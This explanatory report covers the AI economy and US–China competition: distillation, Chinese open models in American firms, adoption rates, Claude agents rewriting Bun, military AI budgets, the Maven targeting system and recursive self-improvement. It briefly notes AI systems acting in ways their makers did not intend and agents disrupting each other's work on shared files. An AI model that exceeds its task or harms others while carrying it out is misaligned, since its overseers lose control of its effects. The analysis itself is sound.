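Downloadable weights let a company build on another company's finished model. In March 2026 Anysphere, the American company behind the programming tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 and said it performed about as well as the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere later disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Luong counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

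A company can also learn from a closed model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. It sends the stronger model many questions and collects the replies. It then adjusts its own model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

Here x_i is one of N questions, y_i is the stronger model's answer, and p_θ(y_i | x_i) is the probability that the new model, with weights θ, would give the same answer. L falls as the new model becomes more likely to give the stronger model's answers. The company still needs chips and a reasonably good model of its own, but it avoids much of the expensive trial and error that produced those answers.

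American developers generally forbid customers to train competing models this way. The House Homeland Security Committee says federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers in bulk. The committee also attributes much of China's apparent progress to such copying. That claim is harder to establish, because nobody has seen how the same companies would have done without the copied answers. Even Mahmood, who accuses China of a state-backed campaign of theft, accepts that its companies have sometimes competed legitimately.

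Distillation also works best for a follower, because a company can copy only answers that a stronger model already gives. By then, the stronger model's developer is working on its next model. Interconnects describes open-weight models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible. But once an open-weight model can do a job, the price of that job falls sharply.

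### Chinese models in American companies

Knowledge and products also move from China to the United States. The House committees looked at Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere as examples of American companies that use Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, an article for the news site The Record, that the companies used the models to help customers, write software and take inventory. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap."

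Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts each day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This summary of the committees' findings adds that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer. Airbnb's choice therefore gave Alibaba influence and a well-known user but no direct payment, while an American company earned money from running the servers.

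It is hard to tell how common this is. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI work grew from 1% in late 2024 to 30% a year later. But the chairmen's investigation concluded that much of the use in the United States is hard to track. A company that downloads a model can rename it and build it into a product without telling anyone, so the 30% figure can only be a rough guess.

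The chairmen compare Chinese models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American telephone companies bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace the equipment. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support an American open-weight alternative.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that already has a model's weights can keep using them even if China stops supplying new versions, and data on an American server does not have to go to China. But nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned, so hidden flaws are a reasonable worry. The company could also lose access to later models, and its copy would soon fall behind because the leading models improve every few months. Some Chinese licenses now require large commercial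 users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Airbnb chose a supplier on price and quality, as companies usually do in a commercial race, although many people in Washington see the supplier's country as the opponent in an arms race. But countries can trade with each other during an arms race, as Britain and Germany did heavily while they were building dreadnoughts.

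### First use, regular use and productivity

AI reached its first users much faster than electricity did. In August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 40% of American adults used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. More than a billion people worldwide now use AI.

| | Electricity in the United States | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First use | 3% of homes had electric lighting in 1900, two decades after Edison's lamp | 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 |
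| Regular use in business | Electric motors made up 4.8% of factory drive capacity in 1899 and 53% in 1919 | 69% of firms in a recent survey used AI, but executives used it for only 1.5 hours a week |
| Productivity | Growth in factory output per hour rose sharply in the 1920s | Firms in the same survey reported little change so far |

*AI: A Normal Technology?*, a review of recent research, cites two surveys of firms. In the first, firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while their employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%. In the second, the share of finance firms investing in AI rose from 59% in 2025 to 82% in 2026, and firms thought AI had helped them more than their results showed. Revenue may take time to catch up, or managers may be overestimating AI's benefits.

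Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* explains that economists distinguish between how many firms adopt a technology and how much each one changes its work. The 69% figure measures only adoption. A firm can count as a user if a few employees ask a chatbot to improve their emails, just as a mill counted as electrified if it had one motor in the basement.

Wide use of AI has little effect on overall productivity when people use it for only a small share of their work. *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a finding that 40% of adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all American work hours. The corresponding gain in labor productivity was 0.125 to 0.875%, which implies that work done with AI was about 25% more productive.

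gain in productivity = share of hours × gain in those hours

3.5% × 25% = 0.875%

The survey's 1.5 hours a week is about 3.75% of a 40-hour week, which would give a gain of just over 0.9% on the same assumption. Executives are not typical workers, so this shows only the rough scale. The method also works less well as companies start using agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An agent may work all night after a person spends five minutes giving it instructions.

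A company can open an AI account in minutes, but redesigning a workplace means changing what people do and who is responsible for it. Suppose an insurance company uses AI to draft its letters to customers. If each claim still waits a week for the same manager's approval, customers will hardly notice. To save that week, the company would have to decide which claims need no approval, who answers for mistakes, and what the manager should do instead. Damron's cotton mills had a similar choice, and a full change seems to have worked better than a partial one.

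### Why adoption can lag behind invention

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, even if the models improve quickly. They describe four stages. Researchers invent new methods, such as language models, and companies build products with them. People and firms then decide whether to adopt those products, and wide diffusion can also require changes to organizations, laws and social customs. In his slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan matches each stage with a kind of evidence. Tests of models measure progress in invention, studies of people using a product show whether it helps, surveys measure adoption, and economic statistics eventually record the wider effects.

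A model can pass an exam long before it is useful in the corresponding job. Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. Mistakes like this are a good reason for hospitals to adopt AI slowly.

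Products also improve through use, which limits how fast developers can learn. A program can play millions of chess games against itself in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Much of what a company's employees know isn't written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each company.

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the point as "deployment is not diffusion." Their best example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Almost a year after OpenAI made these better models available to everyone in ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This weakens the example, since OpenAI removed much of the obstacle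 by changing the product.

The delay could also be shorter for AI. An article on earlier industrial revolutions in the IMF (2025) magazine *Finance & Development* describes the productivity gains from information technology as "historically unprecedented in their speed and magnitude" compared with those from steam. Two of the main causes of electricity's delay in factories were the need for new wires and new buildings. AI needs no new wires to reach its customers, and they usually don't need new buildings to use it.

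*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. This is a fair objection. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, though even then they expect the main obstacles to lie outside the technology.

Their thesis is also hard to test. They write that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it, because it concerns adoption and not capability. Only a large change in how companies work, within a few years instead of decades, would count against it. Software is the best place to look for such a change, because programmers have adopted AI unusually fast and face few regulations.

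### Rewriting a program in eleven days

Bun is a popular tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written most of it in a language called Zig and was tired of crashes caused by mistakes in managing memory. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program runs. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. In May 2026 Claude rewrote them in 11 days under his supervision.

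Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel, producing about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for mistakes. Early on, the copies disrupted each other's work by using commands that affected shared files, so Sumner had to change their instructions. None of the new code worked at first. Claude then fixed the errors until the program passed Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks.

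Rewriting a program used to take so long that programmers kept changing the original in the meantime. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate could grow to more than two years as they added features to the old version. Bun's rewrite took eleven days, which left little time for such changes, so AI removed a cause of delay as well as writing the code faster.

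Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun, and he used a version of Claude that was not yet on sale. But Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June 17, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed." Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found convincing evidence that his own copy of Claude Code contained the Rust version.

The rewrite is evidence against any claim that AI is good only at tests. But it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account better than it first appears, because Sumner already had tests for the program, knew it thoroughly and could decide alone to go ahead. Although the way he worked was new, he asked for the same design and behavior as before, much as the mill at Taftville replaced its engines and kept its shafts.

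Other programmers have gained less. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased the amount of code eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. They explain that AI has sped up building software more than deciding what to build or making sure that it works.

A standard formula shows how much this matters. If writing code takes a share s of a programmer's time and AI makes it k times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

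1 / (1 − s + s/k)

Earlier studies found that programmers spend anywhere from 9 to 61% of their day writing code. If AI makes that part of the job eight times as fast, a programmer at the low end will finish only about 9% more work, while one at the high end will finish more than twice as much. A 30% increase corresponds to spending about 26% of the day writing code. This estimate is only approximate, because producing eight times as much code does not necessarily mean working eight times as fast. Similarly, factory owners who saved a quarter of their coal reduced their total costs only slightly when coal was a small part of them.

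The formula assumes that AI doesn't change the rest of the job. Narayanan and Kapoor think this will largely hold, because people will still have to choose what to build and answer for the result. But Claude also did much of the checking on Bun, by reviewing its own code and running the tests. If AI takes over more of that work, the other 74% of the job will shrink as well. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that eight times as much code has not meant eight times as much finished software. But they are more confident that better models won't change this than the evidence justifies, since capable agents have been in wide use for only about a year.

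### Whether a few suppliers will last

A frontier model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. As in Klepper's account of the car industry, this favors large companies, which can spread the cost of research over more sales. Klepper's assumption that rivals soon copy each improvement also roughly holds in AI.

Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month, after running costs, for as long as it is the best available. If it stays the best for a year, it pays for itself. If rivals match it after four months and competition pushes the price down to the cost of running it, the developer earns $2 billion and loses $4 billion. To break even, it would have to earn three times as much in each of those four months. Fast copying helps AI spread, but it may reduce the number of companies that can afford to stay at the frontier.

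Competition regulators have warned that a few companies could increase their control over computing power, cloud services and data, according to Brookings. Developers of closed models may also learn from their customers in ways that others can't copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that training directly on users' feedback could give closed models a lead in at least one area. It also predicts that open-weight models will do a growing share of repetitive work, for which companies need a cheap model that is good enough.

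AI has no equivalent of the wires that made electric utilities local monopolies, since a business can often switch models by changing a small part of its software. Cars are a closer comparison, because that industry shrank to a few companies without any such physical limit. But Anysphere could start with Kimi, a free AI model, while a small car maker couldn't start with a free copy of last year's Ford. The most likely result is a handful of companies at the frontier and many cheaper suppliers a few months behind.

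Someone has to keep paying to develop AI models that others can download for free. Alibaba can support Qwen with profits from its other businesses, but smaller Chinese developers depend more on investors and the state. If that funding runs out, or Beijing decides to keep the best Chinese models within China, the cheaper suppliers could fall further behind and the leading companies could raise their prices.

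## What governments and armed forces are doing with AI

AI companies sell mostly to private customers, but armed forces are buying more AI, and governments have begun to decide who may sell the best chips and models. In 2021 Scharre concluded in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that military competition in AI was not an arms race, mainly because it involved so little money. He relied on a Bloomberg Government estimate that the US Defense Department put about $5 billion into AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7% of its budget. In October 2025 he told Rodriguez that the share was about 1%, and that AI was therefore "not even a priority", despite what defense leaders claimed. Six months later, the department asked Congress for more than $100 billion for AI and drones.

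### Three ways to measure American spending

Wallace's test is whether the total military spending of two rivals grows by more than 10% a year after inflation. The newest American totals are in the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department asked for $1,450 billion for 2027, but $350 billion of that depends on a separate bill. The administration wanted Congress to pass that bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

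AI's part of the budget is harder to follow. When a reporter asked for the AI total at the Department of War's *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, officials instead gave $13.4 billion for "autonomy and autonomous systems", which they were listing separately for the first time. That money was spread over 348 budget lines, according to Sherman's *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (2025). The record is clearer for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which develops and buys drones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) gives the group's figures for both years.

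| | 2026 | 2027, full request | 2027, without the extra $350 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole defense budget | $1,009 billion | $1,450 billion (+44%) | $1,100 billion (+9%) |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $13.4 billion (request) | $54.0 billion (+303%) | $14.8 billion (+10%) |
| DAWG | $0.23 billion | $54.6 billion (+24,070%) | $1 billion (+343%) |
| AI and autonomy as a share of the whole budget | No total for AI | About 8% | At most 2.5% |

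The growth rates are not adjusted for inflation, and the 2026 figure for autonomy may include some one-time funding. DAWG's request overlaps with the budget line for autonomous systems but also covers defenses against drones.

With the full request, total American spending would easily pass Wallace's line. It had already risen by 17% in 2026. Without the extra $350 billion, it would have grown by 13% a year over two years, or about 10% a year if inflation were 3%, almost exactly on the line. Even that rate may be too high, because Wallace counted what governments spent, whereas these figures count what Congress allows the department to commit. The 2026 total includes $151.5 billion from a 2025 law, and an official at the briefing said such money is available for ten years.

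Congress is unlikely to approve the full $350 billion request. House Republicans proposed $60 billion for defense instead, and the Senate had not voted on any version before the November elections, according to Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (2026). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

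Senators instead moved nearly $69 billion of the extra money into the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG. The $3 billion is about 13 times what DAWG had in 2026, but about a twentieth of what the administration wanted.

Wallace also required the growth to come from military competition between the rivals. Some of it does, since the Department of War lists deterring China among its four main aims. But the $350 billion includes almost $30 billion to repair barracks and other buildings, and some of the other spending follows recent fighting, which does not necessarily make it part of an arms race. Much of the $47 billion for munitions would replace or add to stocks that the war with Iran has run down, and Rogers said that any smaller bill would have to make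 up for what operations in Venezuela and Iran had cost.

China's figures are less certain. Its official defense budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, when inflation was close to zero. That is faster than Wallace's normal rate but short of an arms race. The official budget was about $246 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon puts China's real spending at nearly $1 trillion a year in equivalent dollars, with annual rises of up to 15%, according to Newsroom America's *Deputy Secretary of War Feinberg Releases Economic Analysis of Trump's FY27 Budget* (2026). The official figure leaves out some military spending, and a dollar buys more in China, so actual spending is probably between the two figures. However, Feinberg was trying to persuade Congress to fund the American defense request, and "up to 15%" could describe a single year.

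On total spending, the United States is near or above Wallace's threshold, and China is above it only by the Pentagon's highest figure. This is not enough to show that both countries' spending is growing abnormally at the same time, though they are much closer to that than in 2021.

### What the AI money would buy

The 2027 request includes $58.5 billion for AI and for the systems that connect commanders, sensors and weapons. Of this, $46 billion would pay for what the Department of War calls a "sovereign AI Arsenal", and most of that money would go to computing. The department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) describes government-owned AI infrastructure, regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, and computers in containers that units could take into the field. The department's offices have been buying AI chips separately, and it thinks buying them together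 would cost less. All $46 billion depends on the bill that Rogers expects to fail.

Much of the drone money isn't for AI either. The department wants $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance program. Of that, $16.9 billion would buy drones and encourage companies to make more of them, $14.4 billion would pay for defenses against enemy drones, $13.5 billion would supply drones in the field, and $4.3 billion would train and support the people who use them. Only $4.5 billion is specifically for software and connections that let drones work together. A drone that a soldier steers by remote control may use no AI, so the growth in drone spending greatly overstates the growth in military AI.

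DAWG's history gives reason to doubt that it would quickly turn even an approved budget into working equipment. It took over Replicator, a program the Pentagon announced in 2023 to counter China with large numbers of cheap drones. Defense One (2026) reports that by 2025 Replicator was "limping along", without steady funding or a permanent home.

In June 2026 President Trump signed two orders telling the government and the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the emergency budget request that followed had $67.1 billion for defense but no dedicated money for the necessary software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". Commanders usually buy such software with money from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the Iran war had drained those accounts. Lackey's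 company sells planning software to the armed forces, so he has an interest in the matter, but his observation is useful because ordering faster adoption does not fund it.

The answer to Scharre's question therefore depends on the measure used. The growth rates for drones and DAWG look like an arms race, partly because both started from a low base, but AI's share of the budget does not, at least judging by what Congress seems willing to fund. A small share doesn't rule out an arms race, however, since Germany spent less than a fifth of its defense budget on new warships in 1911.

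### Government control of chips and models

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licenses for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, because it wanted to keep this technology from strengthening China's armed forces. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, designed slower versions that the rules allowed, and the department tightened the rules in October 2023.

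In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of one of these slower chips, the H20, but in July it said it would allow them again. In December 2025 the president agreed to let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

The American government would probably not have sold the Soviet Union uranium on those terms. But during Germany's naval race with Britain, several German dreadnoughts ran on British-designed Parsons turbines.

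The US government has also intervened in the release of AI models at home. One of the June 2026 orders called for a voluntary arrangement that would give officials access to the best new models up to 30 days before release, and stated that this was not a licensing requirement. Then, on June 12, the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 Lawfare article, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", argues that companies now need the government's permission in practice.

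Governments normally treat weapons, not office software, this way, so the withdrawal is good evidence that American officials see frontier models as strategic goods. It is weaker evidence of a race, because the order held up a leading American developer for 19 days, and a government that cared only about staying ahead of China would have had little reason to do that.

Official language has been more consistent than official policy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or exceed people at every kind of thinking. The commission offered little evidence that China had such a program. In its 2025 plan, "Winning the Race", the White House compared AI competition to the race to the moon.

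### Maven in the Iran war

Project Maven, which began by sorting through drone video, has become the Maven Smart System, a targeting system built by the American company Palantir. Newsweek reported that it helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

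Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a person makes the final decision on each strike, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab. Anthropic sells the same family of models to companies for help with code and letters, so Claude has both civilian and military uses, like the trucks that armies took from civilian owners in 1914.

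The department wants $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in 2027, less than 0.2% of its full request. A small budget item can therefore make a large difference in a war, which weakens any test based on spending. Two armed forces could race to build better targeting software while their budgets hardly changed. The Iran war doesn't show that such a race is happening, because Iran was not a comparable rival in AI.

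Maven also counts against Scharre's estimate, which he gave to Rodriguez, that the American military was "charitably" five years behind the frontier in adopting AI and perhaps ten. He thought it therefore made no difference whether American companies were a few months ahead of Chinese ones. Claude first went on sale in 2023, so if the reports are right, at least one important military system was less than three years behind. Scharre may still be right about most of the armed forces, but the lead of American companies matters more if soldiers can use new models soon after they come out.

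### Private money and China's plans

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than 12 times the Pentagon's 2027 request for AI and the systems that connect its forces. In 1965 the American government bought 72% of the country's chips by value, but no armed force is as important a customer for AI today. Newer defense companies also receive little of the Pentagon's contract money, less than 1% according to a figure Lackey cites.

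Writing for CEPA, technology policy specialist James Lewis argues that dozens of private companies are competing for profit in AI, so revenue and market share are better measures of success than the size of an arsenal. He adds that nobody talked about an "internet arms race" 25 years ago. The comparison with the internet fits the companies but is less reassuring about governments, which now use the internet to spy on each other and attack each other's networks.

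China's most prominent AI policy is also about ordinary use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. The plan's adoption targets for AI agents and new AI-equipped devices are more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The government would probably put less effort into factories and hospitals if it thought the first country to build some decisive system would win everything.

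The Chinese military is interested in AI. Its officers have written for years about "intelligentized" warfare, and the government encourages civilian companies to share technology with the armed forces. In 2021 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that the Chinese military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. That estimate is now old, and China publishes no figure of its own.

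### The argument over the race story

Arbel and Tokson object first to the idea that the AI race has a finish line. The race to the moon ended when someone got there, but military AI has no such endpoint. One country improves its systems, the other copies or steals the improvement, and the competition goes on. They argue that a country could win permanently only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission, and that politicians who mean this by "winning" should say so openly.

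This is a good argument against the word "race" but a poor one against "arms race". The arms race between Britain and Germany had no finish line either, and neither did the one between the United States and the Soviet Union after 1949. Arbel and Tokson describe a costly contest in which each lead soon disappears, which is close to what Scharre means by an arms race. Their claim that such a contest isn't worth running is stronger.

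In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) asked what countries were supposed to be racing toward, since AI included everything from recognizing objects to composing symphonies. They also expected AI to bring only gradual improvements to existing military equipment "for the foreseeable future", which looks too cautious after Maven.

The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that people are mistaking a contest between American and Chinese companies for one between their governments. The leading AI companies are fighting for market share in something close to a zero-sum game. Its main concern is other countries, such as Britain or Vietnam, which may think they have to choose a side. They would do better to find out which foreign parts and services they depend on and where their own companies are strong.

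Commercial rivalry is sometimes confused with an arms race, but it doesn't fully explain the Commerce Department's export controls. American officials restricted Nvidia, an American company, because they were worried about a foreign state, and Nvidia lost sales as a result.

In a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, traces the idea of a US–China race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, mainly to American companies, officials and commentators. He finds little evidence that the Chinese government was taking part in such a race when Americans began to describe one.

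Some of the people who repeated the story stood to benefit from it. Arbel and Tokson recount that technology lobbyists used competition with China to argue for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The lobbyists' interest doesn't make their argument wrong, though, and China did announce in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for taking the race seriously in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and thought superintelligence could follow soon afterward, giving whichever country had it a decisive military lead. Two of his other arguments depend less on those dates. He argued that American AI companies guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them. He also argued that a comfortable lead would be good for safety, because a lead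 of two years, unlike one of two months, would give a country time to stop and fix a dangerous system.

Arbel and Tokson agree that AI companies' secrets are easy to steal, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If China can take what American companies discover, faster American progress also means faster Chinese progress. Aschenbrenner would answer that the government should make the secrets much harder to steal. The history of the atomic bomb suggests that both sides are partly right. The Manhattan Project had far tighter security than any AI company, yet Soviet spies got in, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. But if Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of months could matter, a lead of four years would be more than long enough to matter.

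Officials can make a case for moving quickly on AI that doesn't depend on superintelligence. AI already helps armed forces choose targets, steer drones and find weaknesses in computer networks. A country that enters a war without these tools may not have time to get them, as the United States learned with aircraft in the First World War. A peacetime government can't know when a war will start, so buying too early may be sensible. This is a strong argument for buying military AI and training people to use it, but a much weaker one for seeking "global dominance" in AI as a whole, which is how the White House defines winning.

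### How belief in a race can create one

Arbel and Tokson think that believing in an AI arms race may create one. If American officials wrongly believe that China is racing, they might double their spending on military AI. Chinese officials would see the increase but not the reasons for it, so they would prepare for the worst and spend more too. The Americans would then have real evidence for what they believed at the start. This is a version of the security dilemma in which the first increase in spending is based on a mistake.

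A small change to Richardson's equations shows how much a mistake can matter. Suppose each country overestimates the other's spending by a fraction e. The first equation becomes

dx/dt = k(1 + e)y − ax + g

If the two countries are alike, their spending settles at

x = g / (a − k(1 + e))

In the earlier stable example, k was 0.2, a was 0.4 and g was 2, so each country ended up spending 10 billion a year. If each overestimates the other's spending by 50%, each ends up spending 2/(0.4 − 0.3) = 20 billion, twice as much, although neither has become more hostile. If each thinks the other spends twice what it really does, the denominator is zero and their spending never settles.

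Errors of that size are plausible. The two figures for China's military budget, $246 billion and nearly $1 trillion, differ by a factor of four, and AI is even harder to judge. Scharre told Rodriguez that one can count a rival's ships and tanks but can't measure how well its software coordinates drones. The British in 1909 and the Americans in the late 1950s misjudged weapons that were much easier to see.

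Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) go further in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, calling arms-race dynamics in military AI "already observable". They point to small wars, where armed forces can try out AI and rivals can watch what works. They write that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange what they learn. This is a plausible way for competition to speed up. But they estimate only the direction of such effects, not their size, so their paper can't show whether the competition has become abnormal in Wallace's sense.

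No public figures show whether China is spending more on military AI because the United States is, so the self-fulfilling race remains a warning about what could happen. Governments can also interrupt such a race. In 2019 Pascal and Hwang supported official talks with China and Russia about AI in the control of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had no means of checking compliance, but governments that saw every limit as a defeat would have had little reason to make it.

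### Haste without an arms race

Armed forces can take too many risks with AI even when nobody's budget is growing abnormally. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Helicopters can lose lift if they descend too fast into their own downwash. Engineers had planned 103 tests of this danger but, under pressure to stay on schedule, carried out 33. In April 2000 an Osprey crashed in this way, killing 19 people.

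The program manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. No rival was building a similar aircraft, so the rush came from the Pentagon's own budget process. This is a reason to worry about DAWG as well, because an office that had $226 million one year and had to spend many times that the next would be under great pressure to buy drones before anyone had tested them properly.

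Even a slow bureaucracy can rush a weapon into production before testing it properly. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to deployment, yet the Pentagon started production before the first test flight. AI makes testing harder, because a system that works well on familiar data can fail in unfamiliar conditions, and an enemy will try to create those conditions.

Fear of a rival adds to the pressure to adopt AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to put AI into many of their systems and said that "speed wins". He considers moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people want. That could be true of software that schedules repairs, where a mistake does little harm and someone can correct it, but it is much harder to defend for software that selects targets.

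Scharre worries most about speed in battle. If one side lets machines decide when to fire because people are too slow, the other may feel forced to do the same, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge. Stock markets have had a similar problem since programs began trading within milliseconds. Prices have sometimes collapsed and recovered within minutes, before anyone understood why. Exchanges now stop trading automatically when prices move too fast, but no one has the authority to stop two armies.

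## Where AI differs from electricity and engines

Electricity and engines took decades to change factories, farms and armies, and no company or country kept them to itself. Some features of AI have no good parallel in that history. AI can help to design its own successors, and it can carry out a task in ways its makers did not intend. The first developer to cross some threshold might leave slower rivals with nothing comparable, and winning the race to build AI might even harm the winner. Each of these differences is a reason to doubt the comparison with electricity, but none of them automatically makes AI more like a weapon in an arms race.

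### AI that helps to build better AI

Factories used electric motors to make more electric motors, and engineers have long used computers to design faster ones, but people did most of the inventing. With recursive self-improvement, AI would do more and more of it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, counts any help that AI gives to AI research as recursive self-improvement, even if people still do nearly all the work. By this definition, it has already begun. Ord is more interested in whether the gains will fade, make research a few times faster, or keep compounding. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called the last possibility an "intelligence explosion".

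Many models of this process start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is AI's ability, k is a constant, and r sets how strongly today's ability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, ability grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed interest rate. If r is greater than 1, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and A reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to literally become infinite, but real progress could follow the curve for a while before something stopped it.

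The table compares two cases in which one developer follows the same path as another, four months behind. In the first, ability grows exponentially, doubling every year. In the second, r is 2 and the leader's curve would reach infinity after 24 months.

| Months from now | Leader's advantage if ability doubles every year | Leader's advantage if r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 17% |
| 12 | 26% | 33% |
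| 20 | 26% | 100% |
| 23 | 26% | 400% |

With r at 2, the second developer never falls more than four months behind, but its AI ends up only a fifth as capable as the leader's. This is why Ord thinks recursive self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

The value of r depends on two kinds of diminishing returns. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles their progress, because they duplicate each other's work, and each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. Some economists treat AI as a supply of research labor that grows as AI becomes more efficient. With computing power held constant, their models give

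r = 1 + λ − β

where λ (at most 1) measures how much extra researchers help and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and growth explodes. If β is 0.9, r is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent an explosion, but only if they are strong enough, and nobody has measured them well for AI research.

Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time, because developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. In computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, computers are only 32 times as fast after four years. Ord considers it highly unlikely that the time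 per round can shrink to almost nothing, and shows that unless it does, growth cannot become infinite by any date.

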